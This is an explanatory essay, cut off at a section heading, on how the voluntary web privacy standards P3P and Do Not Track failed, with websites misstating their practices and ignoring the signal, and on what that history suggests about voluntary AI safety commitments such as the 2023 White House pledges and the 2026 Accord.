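# What failed voluntary web privacy standards predict for voluntary AI safety commitments

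## What are P3P, Do Not Track and voluntary AI safety commitments?

P3P and Do Not Track were voluntary standards for protecting privacy on the web. P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, dates from 2002 and let a website state its data practices in a code that browsers could read. Do Not Track, first proposed in 2009, let a browser ask websites not to track the user. Both standards failed. Websites often misrepresented themselves in P3P, and most ignored Do Not Track, according to *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022), a study of online tracking. Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises, not required by law, that companies building advanced AI systems make about how they will test their models and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The outcome of most of these commitments is not yet known, but the record of the web standards is some evidence of how they may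 fare.

### Tracking, and the policies nobody read

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and the browser sends back on later visits. Sites use cookies to keep people logged in and to save the contents of their shopping baskets. Cookies also make tracking easy, which the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) defines as the collection of data about user behaviour. A single page usually loads material from companies the visitor has never heard of, such as advertising networks and firms that measure traffic, and each of these "third parties" can set a cookie too. A network present on thousands of sites can recognise the same browser on all of them. Lorrie Faith Cranor's *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2012) points out that the network may discard the data once it has picked an ad, or add them to a profile and keep them indefinitely. (Cranor, a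 computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, helped to develop P3P and later criticised it.) Choosing ads based on such a profile is called behavioural advertising.

The United States had no comprehensive privacy law and relied on "notice and choice". A company gives notice of its practices in a privacy policy, and people choose by opting out of some uses of their data or going elsewhere. Older international privacy guidelines, from 1980, also limited what an organisation may collect and what it may do with the data. According to Cranor, US industry dropped those limits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection regulator, endorsed the shorter set of principles in a report to Congress in 2000. In the late 1990s the FTC had thought the internet was changing too quickly for legislation, which might stifle growth, and had expected businesses to find better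 answers than its own staff could.

With the limits gone, notice and choice depended almost entirely on people reading the policies. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long that would take. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites and took about 2,500 as typical, which is ten minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visits 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, with a range from 181 to 304 hours. The number of sites is the least certain figure, because they had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly audience data, but an error of half would hardly change the conclusion. They valued the time at $781 billion a year for the whole country, when all US online advertising brought in about $21 billion.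 That estimate covers only reading, but notice and choice also assumed that people would compare several sites before choosing one, which McDonald and Cranor thought might double the cost.

A program, however, can process thousands of policies in moments if they use a machine-readable standard, an agreed format that software can act on without a person interpreting it. In a 1997 paper for the US Department of Commerce, Cranor described several possibilities, including a machine-readable label for websites and a way for browsers to tell sites automatically what their users wanted. P3P became the label, and more than a decade later Do Not Track provided a very simple version of the browser's message.

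### A standards body without powers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that develops technical standards for the web by consensus, wrote the specifications for P3P and Do Not Track. Its drafts are public, anyone may comment, and the chairs of its groups must try to resolve all legitimate objections. Nobody is obliged to follow the resulting standards. In a statement of its principles, W3C (2012) wrote that the market determines a standard's success and that "W3C has no enforcement power."

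Market pressure is enough to make sites follow most web standards. If a site ignores the agreed format for images, its visitors see broken pictures, and its owner soon fixes them. But visitors cannot tell whether a site follows a privacy standard, and a site that ignores one may earn more from advertising. This difference may explain why W3C had so little influence over what companies did with data, despite its success in getting pages to display properly. The explanation is an inference from how the standards work and does not appear in W3C's statement.

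The FTC had some power because it can act against companies for deceptive or unfair conduct. No general rule required a website to publish a privacy policy, but McDonald and Cranor explain that the FTC could hold a company to any policy it did publish.

### What AI companies promise and publish

Some AI commitments are pledges that several companies sign together. In the best known, from July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their systems for safety and report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls these the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments, and lists several successors, including a set from a 2024 summit in Seoul. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord),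 which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's name for AI.

Other commitments are policies that a company writes for itself. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

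A risk disclosure is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released one, called a system card, with GPT-4 in 2023. The card shows how an early version of the model and the finished version answered the same dangerous requests.

All three are close to pure self-regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways to govern AI, defines self-regulation as arrangements in which the participating companies set the standards themselves and enforcement rests on "reputation, contract, and bilateral pressure". The definition excludes schemes with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, though the paper notes that an industry could build those. P3P and Do Not Track also fit this definition, although W3C, and not the companies alone, wrote the standards.

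### How the two records line up

P3P policies and AI risk disclosures are both statements that companies make about themselves. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these statements are true, and companies gain from making a good impression. P3P's history is therefore evidence about how honestly and fully companies describe themselves when few people check.

Do Not Track was a request that companies had no obligation to follow, and a company made a commitment only when it said it would honour the signal. This resembles an AI safety commitment, where the question is whether the company keeps its word when doing so costs money. The comparison is looser than the one for P3P, because a Do Not Track request came from a particular user with every page, whereas an AI company makes its promise once, to a government or the public. A safety framework fits both comparisons, because it contains promises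 about future conduct and the company then reports on that conduct in its disclosures. Pairing the web standards with AI commitments in this way is an inference that helps sort the evidence but proves nothing by itself.

Another difference is that most AI frameworks and disclosures are prose, not code. Some browsers checked a site's P3P codes and blocked its cookies if the codes were unsatisfactory. No comparable program checks a system card and blocks the model, so the tricks that websites used to fool browsers have no direct counterpart in AI. But a long prose document takes patience to read, and it leaves plenty of room for vagueness. In this respect, today's AI disclosures look less like P3P than like the privacy policies that P3P's designers hoped to spare people from reading.

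### Three suspected causes of failure

Most accounts of why P3P failed put weak incentives first. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Comments on Federal Trade Commission Preliminary Staff Report* (2011), Cranor called the lack of any incentive to adopt P3P arguably its largest barrier, ahead of any technical fault. She quoted a 1997 warning from the technology writer Esther Dyson that, without strong pressure from government or the public, companies are too busy to adopt disclosure schemes and customers do not let the disclosures affect what they buy. By the time P3P was ready, government pressure had eased and industry had largely lost interest.

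The second possible cause is the lack of enforcement by regulators. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* suggests that websites misrepresented themselves in P3P probably because no state regulation enforced it. Cranor noted in 2012 that no regulator had yet taken public action over a false P3P statement, even though the FTC seemed able to pursue such cases. The problem seems to have been more that regulators didn't use their power than that they lacked it. This matters for AI because some lawyers already argue that the FTC can enforce AI pledges too, as in the law-firm note *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*.

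The remaining possible cause of failure is disagreement over what terms meant. P3P's designers argued at length over its vocabulary, the fixed list of terms that sites had to use to describe themselves, and critics later called the list both too complicated and too crude. With Do Not Track, people disagreed about something even more basic, which was what counts as tracking. Cranor thought this cause mattered less than the others. She considered the P3P vocabulary reasonable and thought companies would complain about any list that made them choose between set answers. She was not a neutral judge, since she had helped design it, but the companies that blamed the vocabulary also had their own reasons for doing so.

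The causes also interact, so fixing one can make another worse. Cranor told the FTC that more companies would adopt a new standard if browsers and search engines rewarded them for it, but that the reward would also tempt them to misstate their practices, so enforcement was critical. Her comments dealt only with privacy. If she was right and the same applies to AI, rewarding companies for publishing safety documents that nobody checks would lead to more documents, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

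### Who has compared AI pledges with earlier self-regulation

Three weeks after the White House announced the AI pledges in July 2023, Linda Griffin, vice president of public policy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, criticised them by comparing them with earlier technology policy. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) argued that without penalties or a watchdog the pledges were only "a handshake agreement" that companies were very likely to break. She based this on decades of watching private companies ignore "self-written rules". She also complained that civil society had had almost no part in drafting the pledges, that no independent experts would validate the companies' safety tests, and that the promise to report on capabilities needed clearer wording. Her argument about enforcement is reasonable, but her historical evidence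 is thin because she does not name a single rule that a company wrote and then ignored.

Others have made a similar case. Fortune (2024) describes an open letter, written after the first international AI safety summit in 2023, whose signatories said experience favoured enforceable mandates over voluntary measures. The Digital Citizens Alliance's *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People*, an advocacy piece, accuses AI companies of reusing the "same playbook" of promises as social media companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites banking and anti-money-laundering efforts, where international standards worked because regulators or financial markets punished those who fell short. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Accord leaves companies free to define their own oversight. Atlantic Council's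 *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most concrete precedent. A US government scheme for sharing information about cyber threats signed up many businesses, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few of them had shared anything useful. The paper contrasts this with an aviation scheme that did improve safety, in which companies send incident reports to a trusted intermediary that circulates them anonymously. Both schemes were voluntary, so voluntariness alone does not explain why only one worked.

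Some writers are more hopeful. *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took the 2023 pledges as a sign that self-regulation is viable. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it works before a legislature writes it into law. In the law article *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor expects industry bodies to do much of the governing of AI in the United States in the near term, and thinks credible self-regulation can be worthwhile. City Journal, in a favorable account of the article, proposes FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, as a model.

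This camp is closer to Griffin than it sounds, because it defends self-regulation in which someone checks compliance, and P3P and Do Not Track had no such check. FINRA has enforcement powers and a federal agency oversees it. The bodies at the stronger end of Gavoor's range conduct audits and impose sanctions. Even BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulatory programmes, insists on independent evaluation in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026).

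Hardly any of this work discusses the two web standards. Griffin, CSIS, Brookings, BBB National Programs and City Journal all argue from history, but none mentions P3P or Do Not Track, even though these standards left better evidence than most episodes of self-regulation. P3P statements were public and machine-readable, so researchers could collect them from tens of thousands of websites and test them automatically.

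## How did P3P work, and why did so many sites misstate their practices?

P3P turned a privacy policy into answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. A website's owner chose the answers that described the site's practices and published them in a file, which a visitor's browser could fetch and compare with the visitor's preferences. W3C began formal work on the standard in 1997 and on 16 April 2002 announced that version 1.0 was finished (W3C, 2002). Many sites that adopted it gave wrong answers. Some were careless or confused, but the main reason seems to be that Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked many cookies that came without a P3P statement and accepted almost any statement, true or not.

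### From the site's file to the browser's decision

A site's owner wrote the policy in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag. The policy named the company responsible and used a fixed vocabulary to describe each set of data the site collected. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) gives the full vocabulary, which has 17 categories of data, such as purchases, health and location; 12 purposes, such as site administration and telemarketing; six types of recipient; and five retention periods, the longest of which is indefinite. For most purposes and recipients, the owner could add that people had to opt in or could opt out.

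Cranor, Langheinrich and colleagues (2000) set out the browser's part in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.0 (P3P1.0) Specification*, a late draft of the standard. The browser had to:

1. find the site's "policy reference file", an index of which policy covered which pages, by checking a standard location on the site, the headers sent with each page and the links inside the page;
2. fetch the policy that applied to the page;
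3. compare the policy with the user's preferences and respond, perhaps with an icon, a warning or a blocked cookie;
4. do the same for images and other embedded material, which could have policies of their own.

The specification illustrates this with a shopper called Sheila, who has told her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number. She browses a shop's catalogue without a warning, but at the checkout page the browser tells her that the shop is asking for her number and how it will be used. If she had asked for a warning only when a shop meant to pass the number on or use it for something besides her order, she would have seen no warning, and in both cases she could shop without reading a privacy policy.

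Sites listed only the practices they engaged in, so leaving out the code for a practice amounted to denying it. The more a site omitted, the better it looked. P3P also had no way to check whether a site's statements were accurate. Cranor and her co-authors acknowledged this in the specification and left enforcement to laws and self-regulatory programmes.

Under the original, more ambitious plan, browsers would have negotiated with sites on their users' behalf, and people might have accepted discounts or payments in exchange for data. According to Cranor, the designers dropped negotiation mainly because it was complicated to build and companies had little interest in it. Another concern was that it would not help consumers. Her theoretical analysis with a colleague suggested that sites would adopt bargaining strategies that left people's privacy no better off. Another early feature would have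 sent a user's personal details to a site automatically once the two had agreed terms. The designers abandoned it after polls showed widespread opposition, according to *Pretty Poor Privacy* (2000), a critical report by the privacy advocacy groups EPIC and Junkbusters. Without these features, P3P only announced a site's terms to the browser, which could accept or refuse them but not ask for better ones.

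### Compact policies and Internet Explorer's loophole

Fetching an index and a policy for every item on a page takes time, so P3P included an optional shortcut for cookies called a compact policy. This is a string of three- and four-character codes that a site sends with a cookie. For example, ONL stands for an email address or other online contact details, and CON stands for marketing by email or post. A valid string normally has at least one code each for data categories, purposes, recipients, retention and people's access to their own data. A site that sends a compact policy must also publish a full policy.

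Compact policies were less detailed than full ones. In a full policy, a site could say that it shared people's tastes anonymously but kept their contact details to itself. A compact policy lumped all the data and uses together, so the same site would appear to share everything.

Internet Explorer 6 used only compact policies to decide which cookies to accept, and later versions did the same. At the default setting, which the vast majority of users never changed, the browser blocked any third-party cookie that came without a compact policy. It also blocked third-party cookies whose policies it rated unsatisfactory, meaning that the policy declared a use of personally identifiable information without letting people opt in or out. Advertising networks depended on third-party cookies, so many adopted P3P to keep the browser from blocking them. Netscape 7 also supported P3P, but Firefox, Safari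 and Chrome never did.

The loophole arose because Internet Explorer searched each string for unacceptable combinations of codes but ignored codes it did not recognise. It also did not check whether the required codes were there or whether any codes contradicted each other.

Suppose an advertising company collects email addresses, uses them for marketing, passes them to companies whose privacy practices it doesn't know, and keeps them indefinitely. It doesn't let people see their data or opt out. The table compares an honest policy for this company with strings that Amazon and Facebook used.

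| Compact policy | Meaning in P3P | Default treatment of a third-party cookie |
|---|---|---|
| None | No statement | Blocked |
| NON CON UNR IND ONL (invented) | The practices described above | Blocked |
| NON CONo UNRo IND ONL (invented) | The same, but people can opt out of the marketing and sharing | Accepted |
| AMZN (Amazon, 2010) | None | Accepted |
| HONK (Facebook, 2009) | None | Accepted |

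The invented company could honestly get its cookie accepted by offering an opt-out, which is presumably what Microsoft hoped companies would do. But some people would opt out, and the company would lose their data, whereas a made-up word would get the cookie accepted without that loss. Cranor thought that an honest compact policy from Facebook would probably have failed the test. Facebook gave people no way to opt out of tracking, and the shortcut's crude grouping might have overstated what it did with their data.

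P3P's designers knew about this kind of trick before the standard was finished. In December 2001, Cranor responded to Ben Wright's proposal for a compact policy that would pass Internet Explorer's filter but include an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding" (Cranor, 2001). She replied that unknown codes did not change a policy's meaning, so a site using the trick would still be making a statement about its practices. She added that many people thought the FTC would probably consider the trick deceptive.

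### What the full policies got wrong

In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007) measured how far P3P had spread by rechecking ten lists of sites first checked in 2003. Of the sites that could be reached, 10.25% of 5,739 had P3P policies in 2003, and 13.59% of 5,414 had them in February 2006. Adoption rose most among US government sites, from 2% to 32%, probably because a 2002 law required government agencies to post machine-readable policies. On the list of shopping sites, adoption fell from 13.2% to 12.6%.

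The researchers also ran 14,720 policies through an automatic checker, which found errors in 73% of them. Most of the errors were trivial, such as a reference to an outdated version of P3P, and only 9% of the policies had errors serious enough to stop software from evaluating them.

The accuracy of P3P policies was harder to test. Students coded the written privacy policies of 21 popular sites in P3P's terms, and the researchers compared the results with the sites' published P3P policies. They found conflicts at every site, more than 200 in all. Eleven sites disclosed in their written policies that they shared data with third parties but left this out of their P3P policies, although some of them shared data only if users opted in.

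Wachovia, a bank that let people open accounts online, stated in its P3P policy that it collected no contact details or government identification numbers. When the researchers asked about the policy, the customer service department said the bank had never had one. At least in this case, neglect seems more likely than deceit.

Some errors made a company look worse. Yahoo declared more uses of data in P3P than in its written policy, perhaps to cover all of its services at once. But at the medium setting of the researchers' own privacy software, seven of the 21 sites avoided a warning that their written policies would have triggered, while only one site got a warning that its written policy would not have triggered. The sample is small, and the comparison cannot show which of a site's two policies was accurate.

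P3P did get companies to disclose some information they had not volunteered elsewhere. Twelve of the 21 sites disclosed how long they kept data, but only in P3P, where an answer was compulsory. The retention answers were often doubtful, because 11 of the 21 sites chose options that required them to publish a timetable for deleting data, and none of the 11 had published one.

### What the compact policies got wrong

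In August 2010, Leon and colleagues visited 55,636 web addresses, most from the records of a search engine that looked for P3P policies. They also included the 100 most visited sites, 75 advertising networks and the sites certified by TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals. Of the sites visited, 33,139 sent a compact policy. A program checked each policy for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions, and found at least one of these errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that P3P required.

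Certification made no visible difference, as 134 of the 391 TRUSTe sites that sent a compact policy had errors, also 34%. Among the 100 most visited sites, 48 sent a compact policy and 21 of those had errors. By then Facebook had replaced HONK with two valid codes, but they covered only how it would resolve disputes. Hulu, the video service, sent a code meaning that it linked no identifiable information to its cookies, but disclosed in its written policy that it might.

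A few large hosting companies inflated the overall error rate of 34%. Tripod alone accounted for 2,575 of the faulty policies, and counting each domain only once lowers the rate to 24%. But 34% is also too low in one respect, because the program could not detect error-free strings that misdescribed a site's practices. One string, recommended in a blog post on publisher O'Reilly's website, appeared at 4,360 sites and passed every test. The researchers checked 30 of these sites by hand. They could find no written privacy policy at 15 of them, and at the other 15 the written policy did not properly match the string.

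Some errors were clearly accidents, such as typing OPT instead of OTP or using a code that had existed only in an early draft. But Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from people who wanted to get past Internet Explorer's filter and gave no thought to accuracy. One piece of evidence is that only 10% of the sites with faulty strings had a full policy, compared with 27% of the sites without detected errors. Another is that sites copied invalid strings, including one recommended by Microsoft's own support website that appeared 2,756 times.

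Microsoft was offering a workaround for a fault in Internet Explorer. The browser could treat content inside a frame as third-party, and so interfere with its cookies, even if the content came from the same server as the rest of the page. Many of the people who pasted in the string were probably trying to repair their sites. That would make them careless rather than dishonest, but their sites still sent browsers a false statement.

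Internet Explorer would have accepted 99% of the compact policies in the sample, but this is weaker evidence of misstatement than it seems. The browser blocked third-party cookies with honest but unsatisfactory policies, just as it blocked those with no policy, so companies gained nothing by publishing such policies. Even if every site had been truthful, few failing policies would have appeared in the sample.

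### Was the vocabulary to blame?

After the 2010 study, Amazon replaced AMZN with a string that appeared valid. Instead of a proper full policy, it posted a note saying that the format's "binary limitations" prevented it from describing its practices adequately.

While drafting P3P's vocabulary, some participants thought people only wanted to know whether a site shared their data. Company representatives wanted finer distinctions, because they expected people to object less to some kinds of sharing than to others. Some proposals separated parent companies from subsidiaries, or partners with similar privacy practices from those with unknown ones. At one point Cranor counted about three dozen proposed types of recipient, which the group eventually cut to six. When she later designed software to show P3P policies to users, she found no benefit in showing more than three.

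People often complained that P3P's vocabulary was too complex or too crude, and both complaints had some basis. Over 70% of the conflicts about purposes at the 21 popular sites involved closely related codes for customisation and profiling, which people found hard to tell apart. Compact policies were too crude for some companies to describe their practices fairly.

The case against the full vocabulary is weaker, since few critics gave concrete examples of practices that it could not express. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), the later draft of P3P, told sites to choose the closest term and add an explanation if none fitted exactly. A confusing vocabulary can explain why a site chose the wrong one of four profiling codes, but not why a site used AMZN, which is not a P3P code.

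### Early warnings, lawsuits and absent regulators

EPIC and Junkbusters had predicted much of this in June 2000. They argued that P3P was too complicated for ordinary people and that nothing in it would make sites keep to their policies. They expected sites to ignore P3P until users demanded it, and users to ignore it until enough sites had adopted it. They also feared that P3P would delay proper privacy laws. European officials had similarly warned in 1998 that without enforceable rules, P3P would shift the burden of protection onto users.

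P3P's supporters replied that it was meant to complement enforceable privacy rights, not to replace them. That described the design fairly, but the United States had no comprehensive privacy law, so there were few such rights for P3P to complement.

EPIC and Junkbusters were less accurate about browsers. They expected Microsoft and Netscape to choose very weak default settings because both companies made money from advertising and data. But Internet Explorer's default was strict enough to threaten advertisers' cookies, which gave sites their reason to cheat.

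At a W3C workshop in November 2002, panellists from the European Commission, the Ontario privacy commissioner's office and the New York attorney general's office agreed that a P3P policy was as binding on a site as a written privacy policy. But by June 2012, neither the FTC nor its counterparts had publicly acted against a false P3P policy.

Private lawsuits did not fill the gap quickly. In March 2011, plaintiffs brought a class action accusing Amazon of using its compact policy to get around browser settings. A court dismissed the case that December, largely because the plaintiffs had not alleged any harm. After they revised their complaint, the judge let one claim go ahead in June 2012. Others sued Facebook and Google in 2012 over similar strings, and a December 2015 filing in the Facebook litigation included the study by Leon and colleagues as an exhibit. Harm is probably difficult to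 show in such cases, because a person whose browser accepts a cookie it should have blocked rarely loses anything measurable. A regulator that can act against deception itself seems better placed.

Some companies stopped pretending to comply. After the 2010 study, Facebook changed its compact policy to a sentence beginning "Facebook does not have a P3P policy", and Google's began "This is not a P3P policy!" Internet Explorer found no unacceptable codes in either and accepted the cookies. In a 2012 blog post, Cranor argued that Google's sentence was still a P3P policy, and a deceptive one, because it was addressed to a browser and not to a person. The disclaimer was true, but hardly any of the affected users would have seen it.

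### Rival explanations

W3C closed the P3P working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part. That November it published version 1.1 as a note, not a standard, and Cranor and colleagues wrote in it that the group lacked the implementer support it needed to continue. The new version would have let compact policies group data properly, and it included guidance for browser makers on sanity-checking policies. Internet Explorer kept using Microsoft's filter but never adopted the new grouping.

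People who worked with P3P disagree about what went wrong. Cranor blames the lack of incentives and enforcement, while Rigo Wenning, W3C's legal counsel, blames browser makers. "We did not manage to convince the browsers," he told Out-Law News (2009), adding that sites had supplied plenty of information and browsers had done nothing with it.

Facebook explained on a help page that P3P was out of date because W3C had suspended work on it and most modern browsers did not fully support it. After the 2010 study, TRUSTe acknowledged that it did not routinely check P3P policies when certifying sites and did not expect to start. Its president, Fran Maier, argued that P3P had become irrelevant because it was hard to implement and consumers disregarded it, and that this had encouraged sites not to comply.

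The problem began before P3P became obsolete, though obsolescence may explain why companies felt free to mock the standard after 2009. The O'Reilly blog post appeared in June 2002, two months after W3C finished version 1.0. The conflicts at the 21 popular sites also date from when adoption was still rising.

Maier's point about consumers is doubtful too, because most people never saw the information they supposedly disregarded. In a laboratory experiment by Cranor's team, 89 people used a special search engine to buy two items with their own credit cards. The team arranged the prices so that the shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Most people bought from the cheapest shops when the search results had no privacy icons, but a significant number paid extra for better privacy when the icons were shown.

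That result supports Wenning's view that browsers should have shown users more. But he overestimated what sites had supplied, since only a minority had P3P policies and many of those were wrong. Displaying the policies prominently would have given companies more reason to overstate their privacy protections. Internet Explorer did attach a consequence to P3P, which led to wider adoption but also to invalid policies such as Amazon's "AMZN". This fits Cranor's warning that rewards need enforcement behind them, so Wenning's explanation is most convincing when combined with hers.

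A better filter would have caught only some of the errors. Leon and colleagues expected errors to fall if Internet Explorer rejected invalid strings, but warned that harder-to-detect errors might then increase. A validity check would have stopped AMZN and HONK but let through the O'Reilly string at all 4,360 sites. To catch that string, someone would have had to check what the sites did with people's data. AI risk disclosures probably have the same limit, although none of these studies draws that inference from P3P's history. A standard template could show that a company had answered every question, but not that its answers were true.

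## How did Do Not Track work, and why did most websites ignore it?

Do Not Track was a short message, "DNT: 1", that a browser could attach to each request for a page, image or advertisement. The main browsers added it as a setting in 2011 and 2012, but most websites ignored it. No law required them to obey, advertising companies would have lost data and money by obeying, and those companies never agreed with privacy advocates on what obeying meant. The industry blamed the lack of agreement and Microsoft, which turned the signal on by default in one version of its browser. The loss of data and money probably mattered more, because most companies still ignored the signal after Microsoft reversed its decision and W3C, the web standards body, published a definition of compliance.

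### One header and nine replies

When a browser requests a page, it sends "headers", which are short lines of technical information such as the browser's name. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of W3C's technical specification, defines a header for the user's tracking preference. "DNT: 1" means that the user prefers not to be tracked, "DNT: 0" means that the user allows tracking, and no header means that the user has expressed no preference. Someone who generally refused tracking could make an exception for a favourite newspaper, and the browser would send that site "DNT: 0".

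A site could reply with one of nine single-character codes. N meant it was not tracking, T meant it might be, and C meant it believed the user had consented. D meant it was disregarding the signal, and its privacy policy then had to explain when it did so. A participating site also had to publish a small machine-readable file about its tracking, which could name the rules it claimed to follow and link to outside audits. Like P3P policies, the replies were a site's own claims, and the standard included no way to test them.

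The specification also did not define what a site had to do to honour a request. W3C left that to a companion document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), which was the subject of most of the arguments.

Adding the signal to a browser took almost no work. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher who helped devise it, recalled that a colleague wrote the first version in a few minutes, and Mozilla counted 13 lines of code. To honour it, an advertising company had to recognise the signal throughout its systems, stop adding to the user's profile, and give up any extra revenue from targeting that person. Browser makers mostly avoided that work and loss of revenue. Google, which did depend on advertising, was the last of the four big browser makers to add the setting.

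### From a national list to a White House pledge

In 2007, ten consumer groups called for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on “What Base Text to Use”* (2013). The list was never created. In 2009, Soghoian and a colleague, Sid Stamm, built a Firefox add-on that instead sent two headers, one refusing behavioural advertising and the other refusing tracking (Hoyt, 2020, *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*). Soghoian wanted both because many advertising companies let people opt out of targeted ads but went on tracking them. Later versions kept only the second header, which was simpler but no longer made explicit the difference between refusing targeted ads and refusing tracking.

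In December 2010, FTC staff backed a Do Not Track mechanism in a preliminary privacy report. Firefox added the setting in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March, Safari in April and Chrome in November 2012. The W3C's Do Not Track group, which included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy advocates, first met on 21 and 22 September 2011.

At a White House and FTC event on consumer privacy in February 2012, the major browser makers agreed to support the signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, announced that it would "immediately begin work" on letting people use browser signals to express their preferences under its own rules, and expected to finish within nine months. A month later, the FTC reported that the DAA had committed to honour the browser tools.

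The DAA's rules let people refuse targeted ads, but the FTC also wanted Do Not Track to limit data collection. DAA officials later said they had agreed to honour the signal only if browsers did not send it by default, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. The nine-month deadline for the DAA's pledge passed in November 2012, and in May 2013 the DAA was still negotiating what honouring the signal would involve.

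The ad industry's promise on Do Not Track is the closest counterpart in the history of web privacy to the AI pledges of 2023 and 2026, although that comparison is an inference. In each case, an industry made a promise at the White House before anyone had settled exactly what would count as keeping it.

### Did "track" mean collect or target?

People in W3C's group called the two main positions "Do Not Target" and "Do Not Collect". Industry representatives favoured "Do Not Target", which would stop an advertising company from using someone's past browsing to choose ads but let it keep gathering the data. "Do Not Collect" would also stop most of the gathering. Consumer groups, Mozilla, the FTC and European regulators wanted limits on collection.

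The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that a promise not to use data was not enough. Companies had no short, firm limits on how long they kept data, and they could change their policies. Governments could demand the records, and supposedly anonymous data might be traceable to a person. EFF therefore wanted companies to stop giving people who sent the Do Not Track signal a unique identifier, such as a numbered cookie, that could link their visits.

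Advertisers replied that they needed detailed records to catch fraud, prove they had delivered the ads their clients paid for, and satisfy auditors. They said they needed a year of records to prove delivery and might need seven years of records for audits. Outside speakers gave these claims only partial support. The president of the body that expected a year of records told the group that it waived the rule for companies with privacy reasons. Jon Callas, a security expert, thought deleting detailed records might harm security slightly but would help privacy more. Two speakers from Deloitte, however, advised caution about deleting data early.

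Nobody on either side proposed banning all data collection, because a site needs a visitor's internet address to deliver a page. Both sides also agreed that third parties should face stricter rules than first parties. Doty and colleagues define a first party as one that the user intends to interact with, and say that hovering over something or closing it does not show that intent. A social network is therefore a first party on its own pages, but when its button appears on a newspaper's site, it is a third party until the reader clicks the button.

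The distinction let a first party keep collecting data and tailoring its own ads, as long as it did not pass the data to third parties that were barred from collecting it themselves. Some members, most notably Alan Chapell, objected that this would favour large first parties and harm competition. Their worry was reasonable, since a company with many popular services could learn a lot about people as a first party.

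The final text still allows third parties to collect data to limit how often someone sees an ad, to bill and audit, to protect security and to fix faults. They must collect no more data than they need, say how long they keep it, and not use it for anything else. The text does not list general market research as a permitted use, although the DAA exempted it from its own rules.

Suppose a woman who has turned on Do Not Track reads a review of an off-road vehicle on a newspaper's site, beside an ad supplied by an advertising network. The next day she visits a recipe site that uses the same network. The table compares what the advocates wanted, what W3C eventually published and what the DAA proposed in June 2013.

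| Action | Advocates' reading | W3C's final text | DAA's 2013 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper records what she read and suggests similar articles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The network shows a car ad because the page is about cars | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The network gives her browser a unique number | Not allowed | Only if a permitted use needs it and there is no reasonable alternative | Allowed |
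| The network counts how often she has seen an ad | Only without a unique number | Allowed, if the data do not reveal her browsing history | Allowed |
| The network keeps the review's web address linked to her | Briefly (one proposal was two weeks) | Only for a permitted use | Only for a permitted use |
| The network raises her score for interest in off-road vehicles | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, once it deletes the address |
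| The network shows her an off-road vehicle ad on the recipe site | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, unless she has opted out separately |

The off-road example comes from Shane Wiley of Yahoo, who explained the DAA's proposal to the group. He wrote that a cookie numbered 1234 might have a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for intending to buy flowers. For the DAA, only the web addresses a person visited counted as tracking data, so a company could delete them and keep the scores. The woman in the example would probably notice no difference whether Do Not Track was on or off.

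The proposal also fell short of the industry's own earlier position that the signal meant "Do Not Target", under which the network could not have shown her the ad on the recipe site. People had understood the two main readings for some time, and the industry moved away from both as more browsers sent the signal, so the dispute was more than a misunderstanding about a vague word.

### Internet Explorer turns the signal on

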